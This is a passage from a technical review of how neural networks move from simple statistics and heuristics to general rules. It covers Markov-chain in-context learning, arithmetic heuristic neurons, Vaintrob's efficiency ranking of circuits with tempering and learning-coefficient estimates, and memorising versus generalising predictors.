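This network is evidently counting symbols. The real networks went through the three predictors in the order of the table. They began by giving the symbols nearly equal probabilities, and the loss then fell quickly to the level that single-symbol counts achieve. It stayed near that level for a long time, then fell rapidly again. After this second fall, the outputs matched the pair counts and were close to the best possible. By then the first layer attended to the previous symbol, and the second attended to the symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. In transformers with a single layer, the second fall never happened. When Edelman and colleagues made each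 symbol depend on the previous two, they saw four stages, the last of which used triples.

*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) offers an explanation for the long plateaus. It shows that the simpler predictors are near-stationary points of the loss. The loss is almost flat around them, so gradient descent moves slowly there. The result holds in the limit of very large weights and very long sequences.

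Learning the simpler solution may also slow down learning of the rule. Edelman and colleagues trained some networks on chains where single-symbol counts carry no information. These networks learned to use pairs much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain. So a network can learn a partial solution first even if that solution doesn't help it learn the rule.

### Photographs and text with only their simple statistics

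We can rank the statistics of photographs by complexity, even though nobody can write down the successive solutions for recognising them. The simplest statistic is the mean, the average value of each pixel within a class. The covariance is next, and measures how pairs of pixels vary together. Higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels.

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, made artificial copies of CIFAR10. The simplest copy consisted of random images that matched only the mean and covariance of each class of real photographs. They trained one network on the photographs and another, with the same starting weights, on the copy, then tested both on real photographs. The two were equally accurate for about the first 50 updates, so the extra structure in the photographs had made no difference to accuracy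 up to that point. Networks trained on copies from an image generator, which captured some higher-order statistics, matched the accuracy of the network trained on photographs for about 1,000 updates, and those trained on copies from a better generator matched it for about 2,000. The order was the same for several network designs and for a network pretrained on ImageNet.

Refinetti and colleagues also analysed a single artificial neuron that separates two classes with a straight line. The line stays straight throughout training, so the function gets no more complex in that sense, but the neuron uses more detail from the data. The line's direction depends first on the means of the classes, then on their covariances as well, and finally on higher-order statistics.

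Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, trained networks on real photographs and tested them on altered ones. In one test, they adjusted a photograph's pixel values to match the typical values of another class. A Pekinese dog adjusted towards the goldfish class gets slightly redder fur, but a person still sees a dog. The networks were much more easily misled, and between roughly 16 and 4,096 updates, in a run of 65,536, they tended to assign the altered photographs to the new class. The effect peaked at about 512 updates. When Belrose and colleagues also matched the covariances between pixel values, one family of networks chose the new class more than 40% of the time after about 1,000 updates, where chance was 10%. Late in training the figure often fell below chance, as expected if the network recognises the original object.

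They also generated images from the simple statistics alone, leaving everything else as random as possible. Networks did well on these images early in training and worse later, except on easy datasets such as handwritten digits, where the mean and covariance are enough to produce a readable digit.

The counterparts of these statistics in text are the frequencies of single tokens (words or pieces of words), pairs, triples and so on. Belrose and colleagues proved that the two kinds of statistics are mathematically equivalent once each token has a numerical code. They then generated nonsense text with the same single-token or pair frequencies as the training text of Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints, and measured the models' loss on it. The loss reached a low point between 64 and 256 updates, rose until about 1,024 and then fell again. The rise suggests that the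 models had begun to rely on longer patterns, which the nonsense text lacks. The second fall probably reflects in-context learning, the skill that Edelman and colleagues' task isolates. At late checkpoints, the largest model's loss fell as the model read further into the text, as expected if it were estimating the frequencies as it went, but this evidence is only correlational.

Other researchers have found the same order elsewhere. *A Distributional Simplicity Bias in the Learning Dynamics of Transformers* reports that transformers trained on natural language learn interactions among a few words before interactions among many. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) finds the same bias in image generators, both in experiments and in mathematical analysis of simplified models. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) changed the training images so that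 all classes had the same mean, or the same mean and covariance. The second method sometimes backfired because it added clues about the class to the higher-order statistics. Networks learned to use these clues only after many epochs, which fits the proposed order.

It is less clear that simplicity causes this order. Belrose and colleagues argue informally that it does. They write the average loss as a sum of terms, one for each statistic, with each term of order n divided by n factorial. Higher-order terms therefore start out tiny and matter only once training has made the network sensitive to the corresponding statistics. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) raises another possibility, that networks learn frequent patterns first and frequent patterns in natural data happen to be simple. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* gives a reason why frequency would matter: a pattern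 that many examples share gets more frequent and more consistent updates. An experimenter could separate the two explanations with a synthetic task in which a complex pattern is common and a simple one is rare.

### Ranges and remainders in language models

In the examples so far, networks replaced partial solutions with better ones, but in arithmetic a large language model may stop at a collection of partial solutions. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) tested four language models on problems such as 226 − 68, without training them further on arithmetic. Their main example was Llama3-8B, which treats every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token.

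Nikankin and colleagues first looked for the parts of the model that it uses for arithmetic. They ran it on 226 − 68, replaced one component's output with its output on another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how far the probabilities of the two answers shifted. A few components copy the numbers and the operation to the last position in the input, and neurons in the middle and late layers then produce the answer. When they kept only this circuit and set every other component to its average output, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the score of the right answer. They tested only problems that the model already solved, so this figure doesn't measure its accuracy on arithmetic in general. Within the circuit, about 200 neurons in each middle or late layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough.

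They recorded how strongly each of these neurons fired for every pair of numbers. Many fired on a recognisable set of problems. One neuron was active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to remainders, for example when the first number was even, or to two identical numbers. An automatic procedure compared each neuron with a list of such patterns and counted a match when the overlap exceeded 60%. By this measure, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation counted as heuristic neurons. The threshold is fairly lenient, and people wrote the list after looking at the neurons, so some of the patterns may describe their neurons only loosely.

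As a stronger test, Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one type of heuristic. Accuracy on the problems to which that heuristic applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. It did not fall to zero, partly because several unrelated heuristics support each answer. Removing the neurons that applied to a particular problem, whatever their type, lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of other heuristic neurons.

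The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found in a small network also has parts that cannot determine the answer alone, but they are all terms of one formula that is correct for every pair of numbers. Llama3-8B's heuristic neurons each cover their own patchy set of problems, and the model makes mistakes. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, but together they raised the right answer's score slightly less. The errors therefore seem to come from neurons that fail to fire or that promote the answer too weakly, and a shortage of heuristics does not explain them.

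Nikankin and colleagues also did not see one method replace another during training. They examined Pythia-6.9B from update 23,000, the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, to update 143,000. The heuristics accumulated gradually, and deleting 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint. A lookup table could have existed before update 23,000, when the model was poor at arithmetic, but there is no sign of one after that, or of a general rule taking over.

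Later studies dispute how loose the collection of heuristics is. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, report that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a helix, a curve that circles as it climbs, and add two numbers by combining their helices. This method, which they call the "Clock" algorithm, is similar to how small networks add angles. They also used the helix to model the inputs to individual neurons. The heuristics and the helix may both be real, because a neuron sensitive to a number's position around the circle would respond to remainders, and one sensitive to its height on the helix would respond to ranges.

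*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests that the heuristics are fragments of circuits that work digit by digit. A neuron for answers that leave a remainder of 4 after division by 5 would be tracking the last digit, and a neuron for answers from 200 to 290 would be tracking higher digits. The evidence is a small exploratory analysis, which the paper describes as preliminary. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) applied Nikankin and colleagues' classification to three Llama models and found that the heuristics are largely consistent whether a problem is written in symbols, words or code, though less so for division. The neurons therefore seem to respond to numbers and not just to how a problem is written, but this result is compatible with all three accounts.

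### When a set of heuristics amounts to the rule

One might object that a large enough set of heuristics is the rule. For 226 − 68, suppose one neuron favours answers from 150 to 180, which leaves 31 candidates. A second activates when both numbers are even and favours even answers, which leaves 16. A third favours answers that end in 8, which leaves 158, 168 and 178, and a fourth favours answers from 140 to 160, which leaves only 158. None of these neurons subtracts, but together they give the right answer. There are finitely many problems with numbers up to 1,000, so a finite set of heuristics could cover them all and give the same outputs as subtraction.

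The objection is correct for such a set, as far as behaviour on those numbers goes. But a random held-out sample is a poor test of whether a network has such a set, because nearly every held-out problem has close neighbours in the training set that the same heuristics can solve. A better test would withhold a whole block, such as every addition of a number in the 200s to a number in the 300s. The training set would still include all of these numbers in other additions, and all of the withheld answers as answers to other problems. A network with a procedure for addition should be as accurate in the middle of the block as elsewhere. If the network has patchy heuristics instead, the ones for ranges should fail there first, while those that depend on whether each number is odd or even should still work, so many of its answers would be the wrong size but correctly odd or even.

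This requires training a network on chosen problems, whereas Nikankin and colleagues studied models that were already trained. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, notes that controlled changes to the training data would give the strongest evidence about how data shape a model, but researchers seldom make them at realistic scale because of the cost. These changes are affordable in small networks, and a held-out set on which the heuristic is always wrong can make the evidence even more decisive.

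### Word order or grammar

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, used a held-out set of this kind. They trained transformers to turn statements into questions in a small artificial version of English. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A network can get this right by following a heuristic and moving the first auxiliary verb (such as "does") to the front, or by following the grammatical rule and moving the auxiliary of the main clause. All the questions in training fitted both.

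To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, the heuristic moves the first auxiliary to the front, producing "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The rule moves the main clause's auxiliary, producing "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" On a held-out set of such sentences, a network that follows the rule scores 100% and one that follows the heuristic scores 0%. Both score 100% on an ordinary held-out set, drawn from the same source as the training data.

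Which one the networks learned depended on the other training material. Qin and colleagues also trained the networks to copy statements, and varied how many of these had centre embedding, where a clause interrupts the main one, as "who doesn't sing" does above. They trained 50 networks on each mixture, each with a different random seed, which sets the starting weights and the other random choices in training. Without centre-embedded sentences, none of the 50 learned the rule. When all the copied statements were centre-embedded, the networks strongly favoured the rule, although no training question required it.

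Their explanation is that neighbouring words predict the next word well in simple sentences, but centre embedding puts a clause of varying length between a subject and its verb. A network that has to predict many such sentences does better if it represents their grammatical structure. A second task, changing verbs from past to present tense, gave similar results. When 5% of the sentences were centre-embedded, most networks did worse than chance on simple sentences where the nearest noun was misleading. As the share rose to 50%, most came to follow the rule.

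Training on mixtures of both kinds of sentence made some runs erratic. Qin and colleagues tested the networks every 2,000 updates and averaged the size of the change in accuracy from one test to the next. A network that swung between 20% and 80% at every test would score 0.6. Some networks swung widely throughout training, even though their training loss and ordinary held-out accuracy were steady. Those that stabilised ended at either 100% or 0% on the decisive set, and with some mixtures the seed alone determined which. Qin and colleagues conclude that the heuristic and the rule compete, and that a run becomes stable only once the network settles on one.

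The variety of sentences also mattered. Qin and colleagues counted the distinct grammatical structures among the copied statements, ignoring differences in vocabulary. With at least 50 structures, all of them centre-embedded, training reliably settled on the rule. With 5 to 20, the runs were unstable. With fewer than 5, they were stable again, but the networks memorised, applying the rule correctly to structures from the training set and failing on new ones. This memorisation is a partial solution, since it stores sentence patterns and still works when the words change.

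The experiments also suggest that networks do not always progress from simple to complex solutions. Earlier studies had found that transformers can switch from the word-order heuristic to the grammatical rule after long training, a delayed switch known as structural grokking. Qin and colleagues report that this delay arises when parts of the training data favour different solutions. When the data favoured only the rule, the networks learned it straight away, without gradually shifting from the heuristic.

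## The view that a network's parts form a ranking from general to specific

The odd/even heuristic for addition is more general than a stored pair and less general than the full rule. It is harder to say how it compares with another heuristic, such as a neuron for answers between 150 and 180. Dmitry Vaintrob, a former mathematician who studies how networks work internally, has proposed a common scale in a series of blog posts, which have had no peer review. The first of them is *The generalization phase diagram*, the source of the idea that circuits can be ordered by generality. Vaintrob ranks them by efficiency, the error a circuit removes divided by its complexity. (Varma and colleagues used the same word for the size of a circuit's logits relative to its weight norm.)

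Held-out accuracy can't provide such a scale, because some stored items recur in new data, as irregular French verbs do. In another post, *Dmitry's Koan*, Vaintrob gives the example of a quotation from little-known fan fiction that a few dozen fans have shared online. A circuit that stores the quotation will probably lower a language model's held-out loss, but it is much less general than a circuit for concepts related to Paris.

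### A task with a built-in ranking

Vaintrob illustrates the ranking with a synthetic task on strings of ten letters, drawn from an alphabet of, say, 100 letters. The experimenter picks one letter at random, then 100 two-letter prefixes, 10,000 three-letter prefixes and so on, up to 10¹⁸ complete ten-letter strings. No prefix on the list may begin with a shorter one from the list. The right answer for a string is "yes" if it starts with any prefix on the list, and "no" otherwise.

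The listed prefixes of each length match 1% of all strings. For example, the list has 100 two-letter prefixes, and a random string has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting with any given one. Across all ten lengths, "yes" is the right answer for 10% of strings.

| What the program stores | Prefixes stored | Error | Error removed per added prefix (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and always answers "no" | 0 | 10% | – |
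| The one-letter prefix | 1 | 9% | 1 |
| Also the two-letter prefixes | 101 | 8% | 0.01 |
| Also the three-letter prefixes | 10,101 | 7% | 0.0001 |
| The whole list | about 10¹⁸ | 0% | 10⁻¹⁸ for the longest |

Vaintrob ignores the slightly greater memory that a longer prefix takes, so efficiency falls by a factor of 100 with each extra letter. Even a three-letter prefix applies to 10¹⁴ strings, so a program that stores it will also do better on new strings. The ranking therefore includes patterns of many degrees of generality that all count as generalising on a held-out test.

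A program can also include only some of the prefixes of a given length. With all the one- and two-letter prefixes and half of the three-letter ones, its error is 7.5%. Vaintrob plots the size of the smallest program that keeps the error below each level. This curve of complexity against precision, which information theorists call the rate-distortion curve, bends sharply at each new prefix length. Reducing the error from 8.01% to 8% takes one more prefix, but reducing it from 8% to 7.99% takes 100 more.

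The curve depends on finding the smallest program, because a larger one can give the same answers. For example, a program could store all 100 three-letter prefixes that begin with a two-letter prefix, instead of the two-letter prefix itself. That program would be 100 times larger. A student who memorises the forms of every regular French verb separately does much the same.

Vaintrob doubts that real tasks follow this exact curve, in which the resources needed grow 100-fold for each percentage point of error removed. Studies of text suggest that the number of exceptions grows more slowly, as a power of the precision.

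### The floor set by the training data

The table applies only if we can measure error on every possible string. A network is trained on only some of those strings, which limits how specific the parts in the ranking can be. Suppose the training set has a million strings. The one-letter prefix matches about 10,000 of them, each two-letter prefix about 100, and each three-letter prefix about one. A given four-letter prefix has only about a 1% chance of appearing.

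Instead of learning a prefix, the network can store a single training string, which corrects one case in a million. Learning a three-letter prefix improves results on the training data by about the same amount, so training favours it only slightly, if at all. A four-letter prefix that appears in the data usually matches just one string, so learning it is no more efficient than storing the string. The ranking therefore can't separate patterns this rare from individual cases.

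A network that has learned only the one- and two-letter prefixes gets about 80,000 training strings wrong. It could reach perfect training accuracy by storing those strings, but its error on new strings would stay at about 8%. With 100 million training strings, each three-letter prefix would match about 100 of them and would be well worth learning.

### Tempering

Finding the smallest program at each level of error is computationally intractable in general. Vaintrob's alternative is tempering, which adds noise to the weights of a trained network so that the least efficient circuits fail first. The noise follows a rule from physics: a setting of the weights with loss L has probability proportional to e^(−L/t), where t is the temperature, usually multiplied by a factor that keeps the weights from growing too large. Raising the loss by t makes a setting about 2.7 times less likely, so a higher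 temperature allows more damage to the network.

A simplified calculation shows why this removes circuits in order of efficiency. Suppose a circuit works in only a fraction e^(−C) of the possible weight settings, where C is its complexity, and that it lowers the loss by b when it works. Each working setting is e^(b/t) times as likely as a broken one, but there are about e^C times as many broken ones. The circuit tends to survive if b/t is greater than C, which is the same as

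b/C > t.

The left-hand side is the circuit's efficiency, so the temperature acts as a cutoff. In the prefix task, suppose every prefix has C = 1 and the loss is the share of wrong answers. A one-letter prefix then has an efficiency of 0.01, a two-letter prefix 0.0001 and a three-letter prefix 0.000001. At a temperature of 0.00001, only the three-letter prefixes drop out. At 0.001, only the one-letter prefixes remain. In a real network the cutoff is soft, so circuits fade out over a range of temperatures.

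Nobody can go through all the possible settings of a network's weights, so experimenters sample them, usually with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). SGLD starts from the trained weights and repeatedly takes a small step that lowers the loss, as in training, followed by a random nudge. The temperature sets the size of the nudges relative to the steps. If the sampling works, SGLD visits each region of weights about as often as the formula requires, and the experimenter can examine one of the noisy networks or average over many. *Memorization generalization in practice*, another of Vaintrob's posts, says that the method works well on toy models at least, and that researchers are still working out how to check the quality of the samples. It also suggests checking that an experiment that detects a particular circuit in the trained network fails once the temperature is high enough to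 remove that circuit.

### The learning coefficient

The same samples give an estimate of the learning coefficient, a measure of complexity from singular learning theory. Sumio Watanabe founded this theory, which describes learning in models with redundant weights. If we choose weights at random, the probability that their loss is within δ of the minimum falls as a power of δ as δ shrinks. The learning coefficient is the exponent, up to a factor of two that depends on the convention.

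If a solution needs k weights to be right, and the loss rises with the square of the error in each, then each weight has to be within about √δ of its proper value to keep the loss within δ. The probability therefore falls as δ^(k/2). Weights that don't affect the loss don't affect the exponent, so the coefficient reflects how many weights the solution uses, which may be far fewer than the network has.

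Experimenters estimate the coefficient by dividing the average rise in loss during sampling by the temperature. In the example, each of the k weights adds t/2 to the average loss, so the estimate is k/2. If two networks have the same loss, the one with the lower coefficient has the more efficient solution.

Physicists would call the estimate a heat capacity, the rate at which a system's energy rises with its temperature. LaMont and Wiggins (2017; published in *Physical Review E* as *Correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, 2019) developed an analogy between thermal physics and Bayesian statistics, in which a larger sample corresponds to a lower temperature. They defined a "learning capacity" that corresponds to heat capacity, and used it to explain why some models predict unusually well. This peer-reviewed work justifies treating the measurement as a heat capacity, but the ranking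 of circuits needs separate evidence.

Researchers in singular learning theory have usually worked at one temperature, just above the level at which single stored cases fail. Vaintrob proposes sweeping through the whole range of temperatures. He predicts that, for a simple algorithm, the estimate will stay flat over long stretches and change abruptly whenever tempering has removed all the circuits at one level of efficiency. The length of a flat stretch would show how much those circuits contribute in total. He compares the result to the spectrum of a light source, with circuits of equal efficiency forming a single line.

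### What happens in modular addition

Modular addition shows why a network might learn circuits in a different order from their ranking. With modulus 53, there are 2,809 pairs. Storing one pair takes about one weight's worth of complexity and corrects one answer. In the kind of network that Vaintrob and Nina Panickssery studied, a circuit that adds by angles takes at least 4 × 53 = 212 weights' worth, but it helps with every pair. At that minimum, the general circuit helps with about 13 pairs per weight's worth, so it is about 13 times as efficient as storing a single pair, although it takes 212 times as much complexity.

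Vaintrob explains the order of learning in *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, a written discussion with another researcher, Kaarel. A circuit that needs only one weight is easy to find by chance. A circuit that needs hundreds contributes little until many of them begin to line up, after which each improvement increases the benefit of the next. The network therefore stores pairs first. Tempering depends on efficiency, however, so it should also remove the stored pairs first. In the prefix task the two orders are opposite, because the shortest prefixes are the most efficient and no harder to store. A network should therefore learn them first and lose them last.

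Panickssery and Vaintrob tested part of this account at a weekend hackathon and describe the results in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*. They trained small networks on addition with several prime moduli up to 53. For comparison, they trained networks of the same design on random tables that gave the same answer for a and b in either order. Because the answers were random, these networks could do little except memorise them.

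For networks that had learned to add, the estimated coefficient was close to 8p, where p is the modulus. This is twice the theoretical minimum of 4p for a single circuit, and Panickssery and Vaintrob suggest that the networks may in effect have needed at least two circuits. With modulus 53, different runs produced between four and seven circular patterns, but the estimates stayed within about 10% of one another. For the random tables, the coefficient grew with the square of the modulus. Up to p = 25 it almost equalled the number of training pairs, 0.8p², apart from a constant offset, as expected if each stored pair takes up about one weight. The fit was worse for p between 25 and 40. At p = 25, the formulas give 200 for addition and 500 for memorising.

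These results support the claim that memorising is a more complex solution than the rule once the table is large enough. They do not show the order in which circuits fail, because the two kinds of solution were in separate networks. Vaintrob has written elsewhere that he and Panickssery also saw stored pairs appear first and disappear first under tempering, and that the coefficients fitted his picture surprisingly well. The hackathon write-up has no temperature sweep that would let readers check the order of disappearance.

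Panickssery and Vaintrob report that estimates from 25 checkpoints during training rose around the time the held-out loss began to fall, even though they used only training data. But the training loss was falling too, which could also explain the rise. The method is less reliable in the middle of training, when the weights have not settled, and the sampler had to avoid the direction in which the loss was falling fastest.

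In the discussion with Kaarel, Vaintrob adds that memorising usually began only slightly before generalising. In most of the network designs that he and Panickssery tried, held-out performance started to improve rapidly long before training accuracy passed 50%. So although memorising starts first, the network need not fit the whole training set before it begins to learn the rule.

The spectrum that Vaintrob expects for the prefix task is still a prediction. *Interpreting Complexity* provides some evidence from outside arithmetic that complexity estimates can detect memorisation. It reports that a related measure did so in a network for handwritten digits and in a large language model. However, detecting memorisation this way only requires memorised outputs to have an unusual complexity, which is a weaker claim than that all the circuits form a ranking.

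### Does temperature change the coefficient?

A reader of *Memorization generalization in practice* objected to the idea of a temperature sweep. The formula for tempering contains only the ratio L/t, so doubling the temperature has the same effect as halving the loss everywhere. Multiplying the loss by a constant does not change the learning coefficient, because it does not change the power with which the probability falls. The coefficient should therefore be the same at every temperature. As of August 2026, nobody had replied under the post.

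The objection is correct about the coefficient as the theory defines it, in the limit where δ shrinks to zero, but an estimate at a finite temperature can still vary. For example, suppose a network has one weight, x, and a loss of x⁴ + 0.0001x². When the loss is well above 10⁻⁸, the x⁴ term dominates, and the share of settings with a loss below δ falls as δ^(1/4). When the loss is well below 10⁻⁸, the x² term dominates, and the share falls as δ^(1/2). A high-temperature estimate will therefore be close to 1/4 and a low-temperature one close to 1/2. Rescaling the loss shifts the point at which the estimate changes but does not affect the limiting value of 1/2. A sweep can therefore reveal something real about the network, though most of the values it produces are not learning coefficients in the strict sense.

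Vaintrob has since made a similar criticism himself in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He argues that in interesting cases the estimates do not match the predictions of singular learning theory, even approximately, and that "heat capacity" is a better name for them. The theory is exact when the number of training examples goes to infinity while the number of weights stays fixed. Real networks have so many weights that reaching this regime could take an exponentially large amount of data. The theory also assumes that some directions in the weights have exactly no effect on the loss, but small imperfections in a network usually make this assumption false.

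One of Vaintrob's examples approximates a large table of weights by the product of two thinner ones. Singular learning theory gives the right answer if each of the table's components is either large or exactly zero. In trained networks, the components tend to range gradually from large to small, and he finds that the theory then gets even the general shape of the answer wrong. Another example is modular addition trained on squared error. The theory that best matches experiments there treats each neuron's weights as a random draw from a shared distribution, and the resulting coefficient depends on the whole distribution.

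This is a bigger problem for the name than for the ranking. The calculation that gave b/C > t needs only a trade-off between loss and the number of available weight settings, and Vaintrob still thinks the modular addition estimates track the length of the learned algorithm's description. But an estimate from a large network is not a reliable count of the weights its solution uses.

### Circuits that overlap and rules that training cannot find

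The ranking is easiest to understand if a network is a collection of separate circuits, but Vaintrob says this picture fails even in very simple cases. Some circuits work in sequence, so removing one disables another, and parallel circuits can interact. The curve of complexity against precision avoids this problem because it depends only on the best program of each size, not on how the program divides into parts. However, the curve ranks levels of performance and may not assign a definite place to any one circuit. For a large language model, Vaintrob expects perhaps millions of overlapping behaviours, with no visible bend in the curve between regular and irregular verbs.

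He also accepts that efficiency does not determine what a network will learn. His clearest example is parity, the odd-or-even task that Pearce and colleagues set with strings of 1s and 0s. If fifteen of their thirty digits mattered instead of three, the rule would still be short, since it only has to list the relevant digits. It would also be right on every string, which would make it extremely efficient. But there are about 155 million ways to choose fifteen digits from thirty, and a network that has found fourteen of the right ones still does no better than chance, so gradient descent gets almost no guidance. For large enough versions of the task, training cannot find the rule in any reasonable time.

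The training procedure matters even when a network can find the rule. In Panickssery and Vaintrob's experiments, larger learning rates, within limits, led to better generalisation. Smaller ones made the networks more likely to get stuck in memorising solutions, even with proportionally longer training. The learning rate doesn't change how efficient the memorising and generalising solutions are, so the difference must come from how training searches for them.

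## The view that behaviour is a weighted mixture of two predictors

A ranking of circuits is hard to check because doing so requires examining a network's internals. Other researchers work mainly from a network's outputs. They calculate what an ideal memoriser and an ideal generaliser would each predict, and describe the network's predictions as a mixture of the two. On this view, training changes each predictor's share of the mixture.

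The idea comes from studies of in-context learning, the skill that Edelman and colleagues isolated by using an unlimited number of Markov chains. Suppose instead that all the training sequences come from a pool of 50 chains. Each sequence is still new, but a network can now store the 50 chains and use the input only to recognise which one produced it. The number of distinct tasks in the pool, here 50, is called the task diversity, and the experimenter can choose it.

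### A threshold in the number of tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues varied the task diversity for linear regression. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers. The network receives up to 16 examples, each with eight random inputs and a target. The target is the sum of each input times its matching hidden number, plus some noise. The network has to predict each target from that example's inputs and the earlier examples. Raventós and colleagues drew a pool of tasks from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and trained transformers only on fresh examples of those tasks.

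The best possible predictions for this problem have exact formulas. A predictor that assumes only the pooled tasks exist averages all of them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better. A predictor that allows for every task the Gaussian could produce uses ridge regression, which fits the hidden numbers to the examples while pulling them towards zero. For any finite pool, the pool-based predictor has the lower average loss on the training tasks, so we might expect every network to approach it with enough training.

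With up to about 64 tasks, the transformers matched the pool-based predictor and did badly on new tasks. With larger pools, they moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then gave the networks more examples of each task. When the pool was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra training moved the networks towards the pool-based predictor. Above the threshold, it moved them towards ridge regression, although the pool-based predictor would have given a lower training loss. With 32,768 tasks, a network was about as good as ridge regression on new tasks, while the pool-based predictor was still clearly worse.

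A network with limited capacity might store the pooled tasks imprecisely, and this could look like generalising. To test this, Raventós and colleagues built a predictor that replaces each stored task with a cloud of similar tasks, choosing the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. The transformers still did better. Weight decay lowered the threshold, as we would expect if it favours general solutions, though it also made the predictions worse overall. For a smaller transformer the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and adding layers raised it. The threshold also rose with the length of the hidden list, from roughly 16,000 tasks for eight numbers to roughly 65,000 for 32. This rise is modest compared with that in the number of tasks needed to cover all the possibilities, which grows exponentially with the length of the list.

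### Generalisation that fades

Also in 2023, Singh, Chan and colleagues found in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that networks can lose the ability to learn from context if training continues. They used images of handwritten characters from 1,600 classes. Each input had eight labelled images followed by one that the network had to label. Three of the eight belonged to the same class as the last image, so the network could copy their label. Each class kept the same label throughout training, so the network could also memorise each class's label and ignore the other images.

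Two tests separated these strategies. In one, every sequence had images from two classes, labelled 0 and 1 at random, so a network could beat the 50% chance level only by copying. In the other, none of the eight labelled images matched the last one, so only memorised labels helped. During training, accuracy on the copying test rose to a peak and then fell. Accuracy on the memorising test rose slowly, and the training loss kept falling. Earlier experiments had stopped after 500,000 updates, before the peak, whereas most of Singh and colleagues' runs lasted 50 million.

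The decline was unexpected because copying was enough to solve every training example. Singh and colleagues describe it as the opposite of grokking. It happened in networks of every depth they tried and when they replaced the images with word codes from language models. More classes slowed the decline. With the total fixed at 256,000 images, networks trained on 12,800 classes of 20 images reached a higher peak and lost the ability more slowly than those trained on 1,600 classes of 160. Penalising large weights also reduced the decline and may prevent it altogether.

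It is puzzling that the networks in both studies first learned a general method even though another solution would have given an equal or lower training loss, and that some later abandoned that method while others seemed to keep it for good.

### The memorising and generalising predictors

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) offers a single explanation for both results. It uses two predictors. The memorising predictor is ideal for someone who assumes that only the training tasks exist, and the generalising predictor is ideal for someone who assumes the full distribution from which the experimenter drew those tasks. In linear regression, the first is the pool-based predictor and the second is ridge regression.

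They trained transformers on three kinds of task, with between 4 and 4,096 tasks in the pool. The first was linear regression. The second was a classification task similar to Singh and colleagues', in which the network receives a list of labelled items and then a noisy copy of one of them. The memorising predictor ignores the list and uses labels stored from training, while the generalising predictor finds the most similar items in the list and uses their labels. In the third, each task is an urn with fixed proportions of coloured balls. The network receives a series of balls drawn with replacement and predicts the colour of the next one.

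In the simplest example, there are only two training urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 60%, and the rest of the balls are blue. A network receives a sequence of four blue balls and must predict the probability that the next ball is red.

1. The memorising predictor works out which urn the balls came from. The chance of four blue balls is 0.1⁴ = 0.0001 for the first urn and 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 for the second, so the second is 256 times as likely. The predictor averages the two urns with these odds and gives red a probability of 0.60.
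2. The generalising predictor assumes that every proportion of red was equally likely at the start. As with the Markov chains, it adds 1 to each count. It has seen no red balls in four draws, and there are two colours, so its answer is (0 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 0.17.

The memorising predictor's answer hardly seems sensible after four blue balls, but it is the right one if no other urns exist. A network that has trained on these two urns might say 0.30. To place such an answer between the predictors, Wurgaft and colleagues compute its relative distance:

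relative distance = (r + 1)/2, where r = [d(network, G) − d(network, M)] / d(G, M).

G is the generalising predictor, M is the memorising one, and d is any measure of the distance between two sets of predictions. If d is the plain difference, the network is 0.13 from G and 0.30 from M, and G and M are 0.43 apart, so r is about −0.39 and the relative distance is about 0.31. A relative distance of 0 would mean that the network matches G, and 1 that it matches M. For the urn and classification tasks, Wurgaft and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over both directions, which would give a relative distance of 0.34 for this answer. They also average over many sequences.

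The scale assumes that the network's predictions lie between those of the two predictors. If distance is measured as the plain difference between predictions, a network that predicts 0.99 has a relative distance of 1, even though the memorising predictor predicts 0.60. The relative distance therefore means little unless the network is also close, in absolute terms, to at least one predictor or to a mixture of them. Wurgaft and colleagues also report the absolute distances. They set relative distances below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1, and they leave out the earliest part of training, before any mixture of the two predictors fits the network well.

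They then mapped the relative distance against the task diversity and the number of updates. Both of the 2023 findings appear on this map. With few tasks, networks behaved like the memorising predictor almost from the start. With a moderate number, they started close to the generalising predictor and later moved to the memorising one. With many tasks, they often kept generalising throughout training.

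### Loss against complexity

To explain the map, Wurgaft and colleagues use rational analysis, an approach from cognitive science for explaining behaviour as the best response to a problem under given limits. They ask how an ideal reasoner would divide its confidence between the two predictors after seeing the training data.

Such a reasoner starts with a prior preference and updates it according to how well each predictor accounts for the data. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that the prior favours simple predictors, because many studies have found that networks do. They also assume that networks extract less and less from each further update, since the loss typically falls as a power of the amount of training. With these two assumptions, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the memorising predictor is

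log-odds = γ N^(1−α) (L_G − L_M) − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β).

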